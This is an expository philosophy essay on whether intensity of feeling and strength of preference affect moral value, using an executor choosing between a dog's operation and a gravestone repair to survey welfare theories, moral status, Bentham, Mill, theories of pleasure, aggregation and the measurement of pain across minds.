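# How intensity of experience and strength of preference bear on moral value, and whether power confers moral authority

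## The questions and the terms they use

Some beings may feel things more intensely than others, or want things more strongly. Philosophers disagree about whether either difference makes a being, or a benefit to it, count for more morally. These questions arise whenever someone with limited means has to choose whom to help. Philosophers also disagree about whether any being, however powerful, has a moral authority that gives others reason to do as it directs. All these questions belong to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

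Suppose a small bequest can pay either for an operation on a shelter dog, which is in severe pain from an abscess under a tooth, or for the repair of a gravestone in a country that a woman left as a child. The grave is her grandmother's, and for thirty years she has wanted the repair more than anything else money could buy. She is too ill to travel and will never hear whether anyone did the work. One executor might favour the dog because its pain is so intense. Another might favour the woman because her wish is so strong, or because people count for more than dogs. People can easily shift from one of these reasons to another without noticing.

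On most views the dog and the woman are both moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Moral status is the standing that makes those interests count. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Kant argued against cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat humans. A reason of this kind protects the dog for the sake of humans, so it does not give the dog moral status.

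Utilitarians, who think the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare, take moral status to mean that a being's interests count toward that total. Many other philosophers take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the being's sake that can conflict with maximizing total welfare, and that anyone who ignores these reasons wrongs the being. The reasons may concern the being's welfare or something else about it, such as its autonomy.

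### Three theories of welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that giving to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) distinguishes welfare from several things that people confuse with it, including a life's material conditions, how it feels from the inside and how admirable it is. A person who drops a valued ambition to help his family may have given up some welfare, even if his life is admirable, well worth choosing and no less pleasant.

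Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. This division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The paper *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes the division and lists many authors who have used it.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so they focus on valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration, so hedonic intensity (how good or bad an experience feels at a moment) directly affects the amount of welfare. On this view, duration can make up for almost any lack of intensity. If an oyster has some very faint pleasure, a long enough oyster life contains more welfare than eighty years of a rich human life, which many people refuse to accept. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures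 are better in quality, whatever their quantity. His critics answer that if something other than pleasantness makes them better, he is no longer a hedonist.

The other standard objection is that people care about more than how their lives seem to them. Scanlon's example is a man who is happy only because he does not know that the people he considers devoted friends are deceiving him. It makes sense to think that his life is worse for him than an equally happy life with true friends would be.

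Desire theorists can agree, because they hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants (also called preference satisfaction), and the man wants friends but has none. On this account, the wanted thing has to happen, but the person need not feel satisfied or even find out. A natural extension is to let preference strength, how much a being wants one outcome rather than another, determine the size of the benefit, though exactly how to measure strength is disputed.

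Desire theories face a difficulty because people can want almost anything. Someone might want a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, or want blue to have been Napoleon's favourite colour, and Scanlon finds it odd to suppose that such facts make the person's life go better. Some desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, which are based on a full understanding of their objects and involve no errors of reasoning. This excludes some of the whimsical cases, but not that of an admirer who, fully informed, wants a woman he has no connection with to succeed in her struggle. Her success does not seem to make his life go better.

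Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, benefit a being whatever its attitude to them. Critics call this élitist because it allows a thing to be good for someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. On a hybrid view, the items on the list benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or meet a desire. Pleasure can itself be on the list, so its intensity may still matter to an objective list theorist, alongside other things.

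These families overlap. If a pleasure is just an experience that one wants to continue, hedonism and desire theory become hard to tell apart. But they have different implications for the gravestone. A hedonist has to conclude that the repair does not benefit the woman, because she will never learn of it. A desire theorist who counts every desire has to conclude that it benefits her a great deal. One who counts only desires about a person's own life would first have to decide whether this is such a desire, and an objective list theorist would need to know whether the list includes something like keeping faith with one's family.

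### Two ways for a preference to count

Even if the hedonist is right that the repair brings the woman no benefit, her wish may still give the executor a reason to act. Preferences can matter in ethics because welfare consists in satisfying them, as the desire theorist holds. They can also matter as claims to be respected, whether or not meeting them benefits anyone.

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, argues for distinguishing what a person values from what benefits her. If they were the same, pursuing her values could never leave her worse off on balance, and self-sacrifice would be impossible except through weakness of will. Yet people do pursue values in ways that leave them worse off. Some of what Darwall tries to provide for his children will benefit them, if at all, only decades after his death, when little could benefit him. On his account, a person's welfare is what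 one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her, and this can differ from what she wants. He describes a depressed man who prefers isolation and sleep although he knows that an evening with friends might do him more good. A friend concerned for the man's welfare has a reason to coax him out, but she also has a reason to leave him alone if she thinks she should respect his preferences.

Valdman (2007) argues in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences* that the state has a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can outweigh, to help citizens satisfy their autonomous preferences, because such help is part of respecting someone as a person. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen allowed for a similar idea in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, where he treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the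 other.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* starts instead from an empathetic recognition that the wishes of others exist and matter. A mouse's wish for its pain to stop counts even though the mouse cannot state it. If it is enough that a wish exists and matters to its holder, both the woman and the dog have a claim, whereas if claims rest on autonomy, the woman has one and the dog probably doesn't.

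Utilitarians who base their theory on preferences disagree about whether value lies in the satisfaction of preferences or in the states of affairs that people prefer. A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service discusses an exchange between Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg on this question. Rabinowicz defends the second view, on which the repaired gravestone itself would have the value.

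The usual contrast between welfarist and preference-based ethics is therefore unclear. Welfarism is the view that every moral reason ultimately gets its force from welfare. A welfarist can also be a desire theorist, which makes her ethics both welfarist and preference-based. She disagrees only with someone who thinks that a preference gives others a reason even when satisfying it benefits nobody. Two executors might both repair the gravestone, one because the repair is good for the woman and the other because she wanted it. They would disagree if she strongly wanted something that was bad for her on any theory of welfare they shared.

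A theory can treat preferences as grounds for claims without letting the strength of a preference decide how urgent the claim is. Scanlon (1975) argued in *Preference and urgency* that standards based solely on people's preferences rank urgency in strongly counterintuitive ways, though he admitted that the reasons for using objective standards instead seemed inconclusive.

### Status times welfare

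The executor who favours the woman because people count for more than dogs is relying on a claim about moral status. A simple formula shows how that claim combines with claims about welfare:

moral importance of a change = status × change in welfare

*Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calls the product of welfare and moral status "status-adjusted welfare". Status ranges from 0, for things that do not count at all, to 1, for the highest status. Both unitarians and hierarchists, the two sides of the main dispute, can use this formula. Unitarians such as Peter Singer think that equal amounts of welfare count equally in every moral patient, so they give every moral patient the same status and the formula reduces to welfare. Shelly Kagan, a hierarchist, thinks that the same amount of welfare counts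 for more in a being of higher status, so he assigns different numbers.

Suppose the operation is worth 10 units of welfare to the dog and the repair, on a theory that counts it as a benefit, is worth 4 to the woman. If they have equal status, the dog's claim is stronger. If the woman's status is three times the dog's, her claim is stronger, because the repair counts for 3 × 4 = 12 against 10. On the scale that stops at 1, her status is 1 and the dog's is one third, so the claims are 4 and about 3.3. Hers is still stronger, since only the ratio of their statuses matters. The claims are equal when that ratio is 2.5, so an executor who is certain that humans have higher status than dogs still needs to know how much higher. If the hedonist is right about the gravestone, the repair is worth nothing to the woman, and multiplying by her status, however high, still gives zero. Her wish could then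 count only as a claim independent of welfare, which the formula does not include.

The formula also assumes that the units mean the same thing in a dog and in a woman, and that benefits add up across individuals. The Rethink Priorities report gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Even if a silkworm's capacity for pleasure and pain is a thousandth of a pig's, a thousand silkworms at their happiest might not be worth one pig at its happiest, because tiny pleasures might never add up to a big one. Many non-utilitarians would object to the whole approach. They hold that there is a strong presumption against killing a being with the highest moral status, even to save several others, and that multiplying amounts of welfare can't produce this presumption.

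### Four roles for intensity and strength

The formula has limits, but it helps separate four things people may mean when they say that intensity of feeling or strength of desire matters morally.

People who say that intensity of experience or strength of preference bears on moral value may mean that it decides whether a being counts at all, that is, whether it has any moral status. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is the property most often proposed as giving a being moral status. But sentience and most of the alternatives come in degrees, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that a theory has to justify how much of the property is enough, as well as the choice of property. Someone could hold that a being with only the faintest feelings has too little sentience to count. It is more controversial whether desires without any feeling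 would be enough.

Intensity may instead determine the size of a given benefit, which the formula represents as the change in welfare. Unitarians don't object to intensity mattering in this way. Singer, quoted in the Rethink Priorities report, holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad in humans and animals. A worse pain therefore counts for more, whoever has it, even when moral status is equal. Desire theorists can treat the strength of a desire the same way.

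A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. If one being's range is 20 units and another's is 200, the first can never gain more than 20 units at once, while the second might. But a being with a larger range does not always gain more from a particular act. It may gain 2 units from an operation that gives the other being 10. The report therefore compares the actual gains and losses at stake. It also limits the range to welfare levels that are normal for the kind of animal. Even if engineers could breed a pig capable of far greater pleasures, the welfare range of the pigs now on farms would be the same.

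The remaining possibility is that intensity or strength raises the status multiplier itself. Kagan grounds status partly in the capacity for welfare, so a being able to feel more intensely might have a higher status. This risks counting intensity twice. Suppose the same injury reduces A's welfare by 4 units and B's by 12, because B feels everything three times as intensely. At equal status, B's injury matters three times as much. If B's status is also tripled solely because of that intensity, B's injury matters nine times as much, 36 to 4. The report's author sees no clear reason why a life should gain extra value merely because it already had more, and prefers to think that welfare capacity plays no direct part in fixing status. A defender of hierarchy can answer that status depends on other capacities, such as rational choice, in which case B's intensity counts only once.

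People can easily mistake a difference in how much two beings would benefit for a difference in their moral status. Some philosophers think death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for a rabbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status notes that this alone could explain why there is much stronger reason to save the human, even if the two had the same status.

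### Counting and having authority

Moral authority concerns who should decide. A being has it when its judgments or directives give others moral reason to follow them. A being can have full moral status without moral authority. Most people think a seven-year-old has the highest moral status there is, but that it is permissible to overrule her in some matters for her own good. A being can also have moral authority without its interests counting for more. A doctor's judgment may properly guide a patient's treatment, but nobody concludes from this that the doctor's own headaches matter more than the patient's.

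A claim to respect is also different from authority. If the woman's wish for the gravestone has a claim on the executor, he has a reason to pay for the repair, which he weighs against the dog's pain. If she had authority over the bequest, her instruction would be a reason for him to set that weighing aside. What could give anyone's instructions that force is a separate question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the influential answer that it depends on whether following them helps people act on reasons they already have. If a being had a status a thousand times higher than a human's, its pains and pleasures would be a thousand times as important as comparable human ones, but this would leave open whether anyone should defer to it about how to spend the money.

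## What makes an experience deeper, and why that would matter morally

A friend might advise the executor to repair the gravestone because the pain of the dog's toothache, though severe, is shallow compared with a human's thirty years of longing. "Shallow" and "deep" have no settled meaning in ethics. The friend may mean that the longing feels worse than the toothache, or that it is more complicated, fills more of the mind or is a nobler kind of feeling. We can test whether each of these differences would matter morally by comparing two experiences that differ only in that respect.

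### Pairs that differ in one respect

Suppose a dentist drills a tooth for ten minutes with an anaesthetic that fully works, and a month later drills it again for ten minutes with one that only half works. The second visit causes pain of greater hedonic intensity, and hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists can all agree that it is worse for the patient.

A more vivid sensory experience does not seem any better or worse to have if it is no more pleasant or unpleasant. For example, two people might look at a paint chart, and one might see the reds much more brightly, though neither likes or dislikes looking at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Gilbert Ryle, notes that someone may enjoy a typically pleasant sensation less than usual, or not at all, while its sensory quality and intensity stay much the same. The tenth chocolate in a box may taste just as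 strongly of chocolate as the first but be less enjoyable.

Complexity is harder to judge. Suppose two people enjoy the same fugue equally, though one follows all four voices and the other hears a pleasant blur. A hedonist has to conclude that the experience was equally good for both, whereas an objective list theorist who values understanding can say that it was better for the first listener. When people call human grief deeper than an animal's because it involves memories and thoughts about the future, they may mean only that these make it hurt more, or for longer. In that case, complexity matters only because it adds to the intensity or duration of the grief.

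Experiences can also differ in subjective duration when they take the same amount of clock time. Two patients have equally intense pain for one minute, but the second patient's experience runs twice as fast, so that minute contains twice as much of it. If two minutes of pain are worse than one, the second patient's minute should be worse than the first's. This differs from a minute that only seems long in retrospect, since a frightened person may overestimate how much time has passed without having had more experience than usual.

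### Bentham's list

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham set out what affects the value of a pleasure or pain. For one person considering a single pleasure, these are its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, or how soon it will come. For judging an act, he added fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. When an act affects several people, he also counted its extent, the number of people affected. He thought the judge of an act should add up the pleasures and pains for each person, take the balance, and then sum the balances. He did not expect anyone to go through this strictly before every decision.

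Most of the list does not describe what the experience is like. Bentham pointed out that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act. Certainty and propinquity matter to a person looking forward to a pleasure, but having been certain to happen does not make a holiday more enjoyable while it lasts. This leaves intensity and duration. Bentham observed that people pricing property, such as an estate, consider how long the owner will have it and how soon and how certainly he will get it, but never how intense his pleasures will be, because that depends on what he does with it.

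Bentham's list does not include vividness, complexity or nobility. On his account they could matter only indirectly, for instance by making a pleasure more intense or more likely to lead to other pleasures.

### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that it would be absurd to consider quality as well as quantity in everything else but only quantity in pleasures. He proposed that people who know two pleasures, and are equally capable of enjoying both, should judge between them. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, it is the more desirable. If they prefer it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other they are capable of enjoying, he thought it was so superior in quality that quantity hardly mattered by comparison. Mill was sure that such judges prefer a way of life that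 uses their higher faculties. He thought few people would agree to become an animal in return for the fullest enjoyment of an animal's pleasures.

An hour of poetry and an hour in a hot bath might be equally pleasant. If Mill is right, the poetry could still be worth more, but it is hard to say why. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, argues that "quality" is just a placeholder. Someone who knows nothing about cars may sensibly buy the one an expert drives, but he assumes the expert prefers it because it is better, and the expert could explain that it is faster or lasts longer. Mill does not identify any feature of the higher pleasures that would similarly explain why they are better.

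The judges may also prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to pleasure. Mill himself says that nobody would choose to sink to a lower form of life because of a sense of dignity, which he considers an essential part of happiness for people in whom it is strong. Hauskeller answers that Mill is relying on a standard other than pleasure, because he would have to think a man with no sense of dignity pitiable even if the man thoroughly enjoyed living like a pig. If so, the judges' preference for being Socrates shows what they care about, not which life is more pleasant. Darwall's distinction between what a person values and what benefits her applies to the judges as well.

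Choices between whole lives do not show which pleasures are deeper either. Hauskeller would turn down endless sexual pleasure if he could never read another book, but he would almost certainly also turn down every book ever written if he had to give up all bodily pleasures. He takes this to show only that people need both.

Deciding who qualifies as a judge is a further problem. Mill knew that many people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures drift towards the lower ones, and he thought they had usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first. Hauskeller objects that this is circular, because the only sign Mill offers that people have kept the capacity is that they prefer the higher pleasures. A defender of Mill could try to identify the judges differently, such as by checking whether they still enjoy poetry when they read it, but this would not show that they were judging pleasure alone.

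Some of Mill's defenders, including Henry West and Jonathan Riley, reply that the higher pleasures are more pleasant, and Riley thinks they are infinitely so. Hauskeller finds it absurd that reading Mill could be more pleasant than an orgasm. He adds that if a life with books is more pleasant on the whole, Bentham could explain this by duration, fecundity and purity. Brännmark, in *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*, suggests that Rabinowicz's ideas about preference might help a view like Mill's avoid both this reduction to quantity and the charge of abandoning hedonism.

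Saunders offers a more modest reading in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, treating quality and quantity as separate properties that people can trade off, as they do with wine. One fine bottle might be worth more than two ordinary ones, but not more than a whole cellar of them. Mill's wording leaves some room for this, because he wrote of any quantity that the judges' nature is capable of, and a person can enjoy only a limited number of hot baths in a lifetime.

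Mill also replied, against Bentham, that quantity depends on judges as much as quality does, because only people who have felt two pains can say which is more acute. But quality is harder to judge. A patient comparing two toothaches only has to attend to how they felt, whereas a judge comparing poetry with a bath also has to set aside her admiration for poetry. Neither can use this method to compare her own pain with a pig's, because she has never felt the pig's pain.

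### Bigger experiences

*Experience size* (Trammell 2024) proposes that one experience might be bigger than another even if the two are equally intense, where an "experience" is everything one subject feels at a moment. Suppose someone's left arm aches, and then her right arm begins to ache just as much. She feels worse, although neither ache is more intense than the first one was. If a doctor then cures one arm, she can truthfully say she feels better, although the other arm hurts as much as before. The argument requires only that two aches are worse than one. They could be 1.5 times as bad, for example, rather than twice as bad.

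Some subjects may have more room for feeling than others. When a woman who is blind in one eye regains its sight, she can see everything she saw before and more, and the things she already saw don't seem to shrink. If the field in which a being feels things can also vary in size, a pain that fills a larger field at the same intensity would be worse. On the simplest version of this view, which Trammell favours, the welfare in an experience is the sum of the hedonic intensities in its equally sized parts. Size then matters within one experience as the number of people affected, which Bentham called extent, matters across a population. If two species feel an ice bath equally intensely, but one has experiences twice as large, then putting one member of that species in the bath is as bad as putting in two of the other.

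Some evidence suggests that people whose corpus callosum, the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, has been cut have two streams of experience, each of which feels one side of the body. According to trammell, Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities thinks that each stream has, say, 0.99 times the original person's capacity for welfare, which would make an ice bath 1.98 times as bad after the operation as before. On trammell's view, each stream is about half the size of the original, so the ice bath would be about 0.99 times as bad as before. He argues that it would be strange if cutting a brain in two almost doubled the amount of suffering it could produce.

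Brian Tomasik gives a reason to doubt that the size of an experience matters much. A stubbed toe may involve more neural activity in a human than a fatal shock does in a fruit fly, yet the human finds the pain trivial, while the fly's pain is the most overwhelming thing in its world. Trammell replies that overwhelming a field of experience is less bad when there is less in it.

The example of the arms is convincing because one person feels both aches and can compare having one with having two. Applying the idea to other species is much more speculative, since it would require a common unit of size. The idea also works best for feelings located in the body. Dread does not seem to be in one arm or the other, so it is unclear how a bigger dread would differ from a more intense one.

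### An argument for counting intensity

Of all these candidates, hedonic intensity has the most straightforward claim to matter. Philosophers who think that it matters in the same way in every being can argue as follows:

1. For any one being, a more intense pain is worse than a milder one, other things equal.
2. What makes it worse is how it feels, not whose it is.
3. Like features deserve like weight.

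So a more intense pain counts for more than a milder one, whichever beings feel them.

The first premise is hard to deny if it is about hedonic intensity. It would be false of sensory intensity, because someone who loves hot food may want a stronger chilli burn. The premise also needs the phrase "other things equal", because a patient may reasonably accept a sharper pain that ends sooner.

A hierarchist will object to the third premise. Kagan can agree that equal pains in a dog and a woman feel equally bad and still hold that the woman's matters more, because her higher status also counts. Someone who thinks that a torturer deserves to suffer could likewise discount his pain. Both can accept that a worse pain matters more than a milder one within any given being. That claim supports comparisons between beings only if nothing else about them makes a moral difference, and the argument does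 not prove this.

The conclusion is also about pains rather than the beings who have them, so it does not imply that emotional people matter more than calm ones.

### Whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude

The second premise assumes that a pain's badness lies in how it feels. Felt-quality theorists hold that pleasantness and unpleasantness are part of what an experience is like. Attitude theorists hold that a sensation is pleasant because its subject has a favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting it, and unpleasant because its subject has an unfavourable one.

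The main argument for the attitude theory is that pleasures do not feel alike. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, denies that there is any single feeling of "pleasure itself". If hedonists valued only that feeling, he adds, they would have to conclude that nothing good had ever happened. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, gives the examples of the pressure of a massage, the warmth of the sun, the taste of beer and the smell of fresh bread. He thinks these are all pleasures because the person having them wants to be having them. This would also explain why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting something to happen is plainly the opposite of wanting it not to happen. It is hard to see how any two felt qualities could be opposites, just as middle C on a piano is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo.

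Heathwood then works out which wants count. The person must want the sensation for its own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but this does not make the sting pleasant. The person must also want the sensation while having it, because a man might long for the taste of a sugary cereal he loved as a child and find it disgusting when he gets it. Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject wants, at that time and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring.

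In a possible counterexample from Feldman, a scientist makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, although it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist is attracted to the feeling itself, and not just to what he can learn from it, he likes it and it is pleasant for him. This sounds odd only because most people could never enjoy being dizzy. Heathwood's mother finds vindaloo painful, but she would be wrong to conclude that her son doesn't enjoy it.

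The attitude theory also faces a problem, which Pallies and Dietz illustrate with a pair of twins in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. Amy has a wonderful day riding rollercoasters, eating and joking with friends. Twin Amy's day feels exactly the same, but she is averse to everything that Amy is attracted to. If attraction and aversion need not have any feel, an attitude theorist has to say that Twin Amy's day is miserable, which Pallies and Dietz find very hard to make sense of. If these attitudes always have a feel, the twins could not exist, but attitude theorists must then accept that certain feelings always go with pleasure, and they can no longer criticize felt-quality theorists for saying the same.

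Feldman later developed a hedonism in which value belongs to the attitude of taking pleasure in something, not to sensory pleasures, according to a review of his 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) objects that a pleasure with no feel at all is implausible, and recommends that Feldman give the attitude a feel. By Pallies and Dietz's reasoning, he could do so only by giving up his complaint that pleasures do not feel alike.

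Felt-quality theorists can also answer that complaint directly. Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends the unfashionable view that every pleasant experience contains a distinctive kind of feeling. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one hedonic dimension, which would explain why they are opposites without bringing in desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pleasure* observes that people often say one thing gives them more pleasure than another very different thing, and they don't seem to mean only that they want it more.

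Some philosophers also believe in pleasures that the subject is not aware of. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat, and argues that pleasure represents how good something is for the organism. Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, discusses Bramble's claim that unconscious pleasures are a problem for attitude theorists, because it is hard to have an attitude towards a sensation without being aware of it. Unconscious pleasures seem to be just as much of a problem for anyone who thinks that a pleasure is valuable because of how it feels. Either some pleasures feel like nothing and have no value of this kind, or the gut signals are not pleasures.

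If the attitude theory is true, the second premise is false as it stands, since Amy's and Twin Amy's days feel the same but one is much worse. The premise is easy to repair, though. Derek Parfit, whom Heathwood quotes, held that "a pain is worse or greater the more it is unwanted". On this view, the strength of the subject's aversion makes the pain worse, and it still doesn't matter whose aversion it is. The argument works as before, except that hedonic intensity is now a kind of preference strength. Hedonists who accept this would disagree with desire theorists mainly about whether preferences also count when they concern something other than one's own experiences, such as a grandmother's grave.

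### How much worse, and how many

The first premise is only that a more intense pain is worse, and it doesn't specify how much worse. A patient who rates one pain at 5 and another at 10 might put up with an hour of the first to avoid a minute of the second. This could be because badness rises faster than intensity, or because the numbers on her scale are unevenly spaced, so that a 10 is far more than twice as intense as a 5. These explanations differ only if intensity can be measured separately from how bad the pain is. If intensity just means how bad a pain feels, it is not obvious that this is possible.

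Severe pain can nevertheless harm a person in a way that mild pain does not, by preventing him from enjoying other things. Karl Duncker remarked in *On pleasure, emotion, and striving* (1941) that a toothache can absorb a person so completely that he cannot enjoy a beautiful view. Agony may therefore reduce a person's welfare by far more than its own unpleasantness does, even if unpleasantness rises in proportion to intensity.

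A steeper curve raises the number of mild pains needed to outweigh an agony, but enough of them still will. If badness is proportional to intensity, ten pains at intensity 1 are as bad as one at intensity 10. If badness is the square of intensity, it takes a hundred. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as an hour of torture, and no curve of this kind gives that result. One way to get it is to cap the total badness of mild pains. But then the millionth headache would add almost nothing to the total, even though it hurts the person who has it as much as the first hurt someone else.

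In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. This is a claim about what the station owes each person, so someone could accept it and still think that the viewers' disappointments add up to more than Jones's pain.

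Larry Temkin's *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996) raises the same problem within a single life. Two years of torture seem better than four years of a slightly less intense pain. Those four years seem better than eight years of a slightly milder pain, and so on. After thirty such steps, the pain lasts for more than two billion years but may be no worse than that of a hangnail. If each step makes things worse, the long life with the hangnail should be worse than the two years of torture, but most people do not believe it is. Temkin takes this as a reason to doubt that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. Anyone who wants to keep transitivity has to reject one of the steps or accept the conclusion about the hangnail.

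Aggregationists, who think that enough small harms can outweigh a large one, accept it. They can say that nobody can imagine two billion years or a billion headaches, so intuitions about such numbers are not very reliable. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people already accept such trade-offs in practice. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think the inconvenience of driving slowly makes it permissible not to have one.

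A similar argument involves risk. Suppose a million people have headaches, and each would gladly take a pill that cures the headache but carries a one-in-a-million chance of an hour's agony. If they all take it, on average one will suffer the agony, and each seems to have chosen reasonably. Scanlon could reply that these people accepted the risk for their own benefit, whereas Jones's shocks are certain and leaving him there would benefit only other people.

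## Comparing the intensity of experience between minds

Someone who thinks that enough headaches outweigh an hour of agony should be able to say, at least roughly, how many it takes. Ranking pains by how bad they are isn't enough to work this out. Suppose a patient who has had a bruise, a toothache and a kidney stone ranks them in that order, from mildest to worst. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 fit her ranking, but so do 1, 2 and 30. Ten bruises add up to 10 in both cases, which is more than a kidney stone scored at 3 but much less than one scored at 30. A doctor therefore can't tell from her ranking alone whether to prevent ten bruises or one kidney stone.

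### Scales, zeros and units

Numbers that record only an order form an ordinal scale. Cardinal scales also record how much more there is of one thing than another, and they come in two main kinds. An interval scale gives the sizes of the gaps, but its zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Pains can't be meaningfully added up on such a scale, because the totals depend on where the zero is. If a bruise is 1 and a kidney stone is 30, ten bruises total 10, which is less than the kidney stone. Adding 10 to each number keeps the gap between them the same, but ten bruises then total 110, which is more than the kidney stone's 40.

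A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only its unit can change. Changing the unit multiplies every number by the same amount, which cannot reverse a comparison between them. If pain can be measured on a ratio scale, zero is the absence of pain, and one pain can be thirty times as bad as another.

Comparing two minds also requires a common unit. If one carpenter measures a table in inches and another measures a shelf in centimetres, each has a ratio scale, but the larger number may belong to the shorter object. Knutsson (2016) points out that anyone who claims that a group has more happiness than suffering needs a zero and a unit that hold for everyone in it. If Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, the total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, but this sum makes sense only if all four share a zero and a unit. The executor is comparing changes,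 so he needs the same unit for the dog and the woman but does not have to know whether the dog's life is good on the whole.

Within one mind, we might use time to fix the zero and the ratios of a scale of intensity. Skyrms and Narens (2019) develop this idea in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, starting from Bentham's remark that pleasure has intensity and duration. An hour with forty minutes at one intensity and twenty at another is like a lottery with a two-thirds chance of one prize and a one-third chance of the other. Economists can derive an interval scale from a person's preferences among lotteries, and her preferences among such hours would give one too. Episodes can also vary in length, and the zero is fixed because an episode that lasts no time has no value. If our patient is indifferent between ten minutes of toothache and one minute of kidney stone, the stone is ten times as bad per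 minute. This assumes that she cares only about the total and not about the order in which things happen.

The unit still differs from person to person. In an example from Skyrms and Narens, Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both options total 7. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 describes the same facts about him in a smaller unit, but the totals become 502 for A and 403 for B. Multiplying Peter's and Paul's numbers together, instead of adding them, avoids this problem. The products for A and B are 10 and 12 before the change and 1,000 and 1,200 after it, so B is higher both times. But Skyrms and Narens find no sensible way to extend this method to groups in which some people are in pleasure and others in pain. It also doesn't help determine whether a chicken suffers as intensely as a person, because its ranking of the options doesn't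 depend on how one individual's unit compares with another's.

### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that might apply to everyone, the smallest increase in pleasure or pain that a person can perceive (a just-noticeable difference). An experimenter could in principle warm a metal plate under someone's hand until it began to hurt, then keep warming it and count one step each time she noticed that it hurt more. If the kidney stone were thirty steps above no pain and the bruise only one, the patient's numbers would be 1 and 30, not 1 and 3.

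The hedonistic utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö defends a refined version. Someone may notice no difference between pains A and B, or between B and C, and still notice that C is worse than A. Tännsjö infers that B lies between A and C, so both unnoticed differences are real and should count.

An experimenter cannot compare the intensity of two people's pain just by counting the steps each can distinguish. Suppose Adam can distinguish forty steps between no pain and his worst pain, and Bob only twenty. Adam's worst pain may be twice as bad as Bob's. Or the two pains may be equally bad, and Adam may just be better at telling pains apart, as a trained musician can distinguish more notes within an octave without hearing a wider octave. Two minds with equal counts may also differ in intensity. If Bob and a trout both had twenty steps, each of the trout's could still be much smaller than Bob's.

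Knutsson raises this objection and quotes Tännsjö's reply. Tännsjö thinks that once the indirectly noticeable differences count too, the method no longer favours people who discriminate finely but people who feel more, and that a hedonistic utilitarian should be happy with that. But this reply requires some way to tell the two kinds of people apart, and counting steps does not provide one.

A brain scanner could not by itself show how the intensity of one person's experience compares with another's. Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would measure pleasure and pain directly. Its makers would first have to decide which activity in one person's brain amounts to twice the pain of a given activity in another's, which is the comparison they wanted the instrument to make.

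### Whether there are amounts to measure

Knutsson suspects that there are no quantities of pleasure, pain or welfare with enough structure to be added up, and he notes that most economists also reject this kind of measurement. He holds this view partly because happiness and suffering may be too unlike to share a scale. It hardly makes sense to say that a man has close friendships five times as much as he is being deceived, and comparing an amount of joy with an amount of agony may make no more sense.

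Knutsson also thinks that people who seem to be estimating amounts of suffering and enjoyment are partly expressing their values. Two naturalists might agree about everything a wild deer feels in its life but disagree about whether that life contains more suffering than enjoyment. On his account, they probably disagree about which lives are worth living, and no further fact about the deer would show that either had miscounted.

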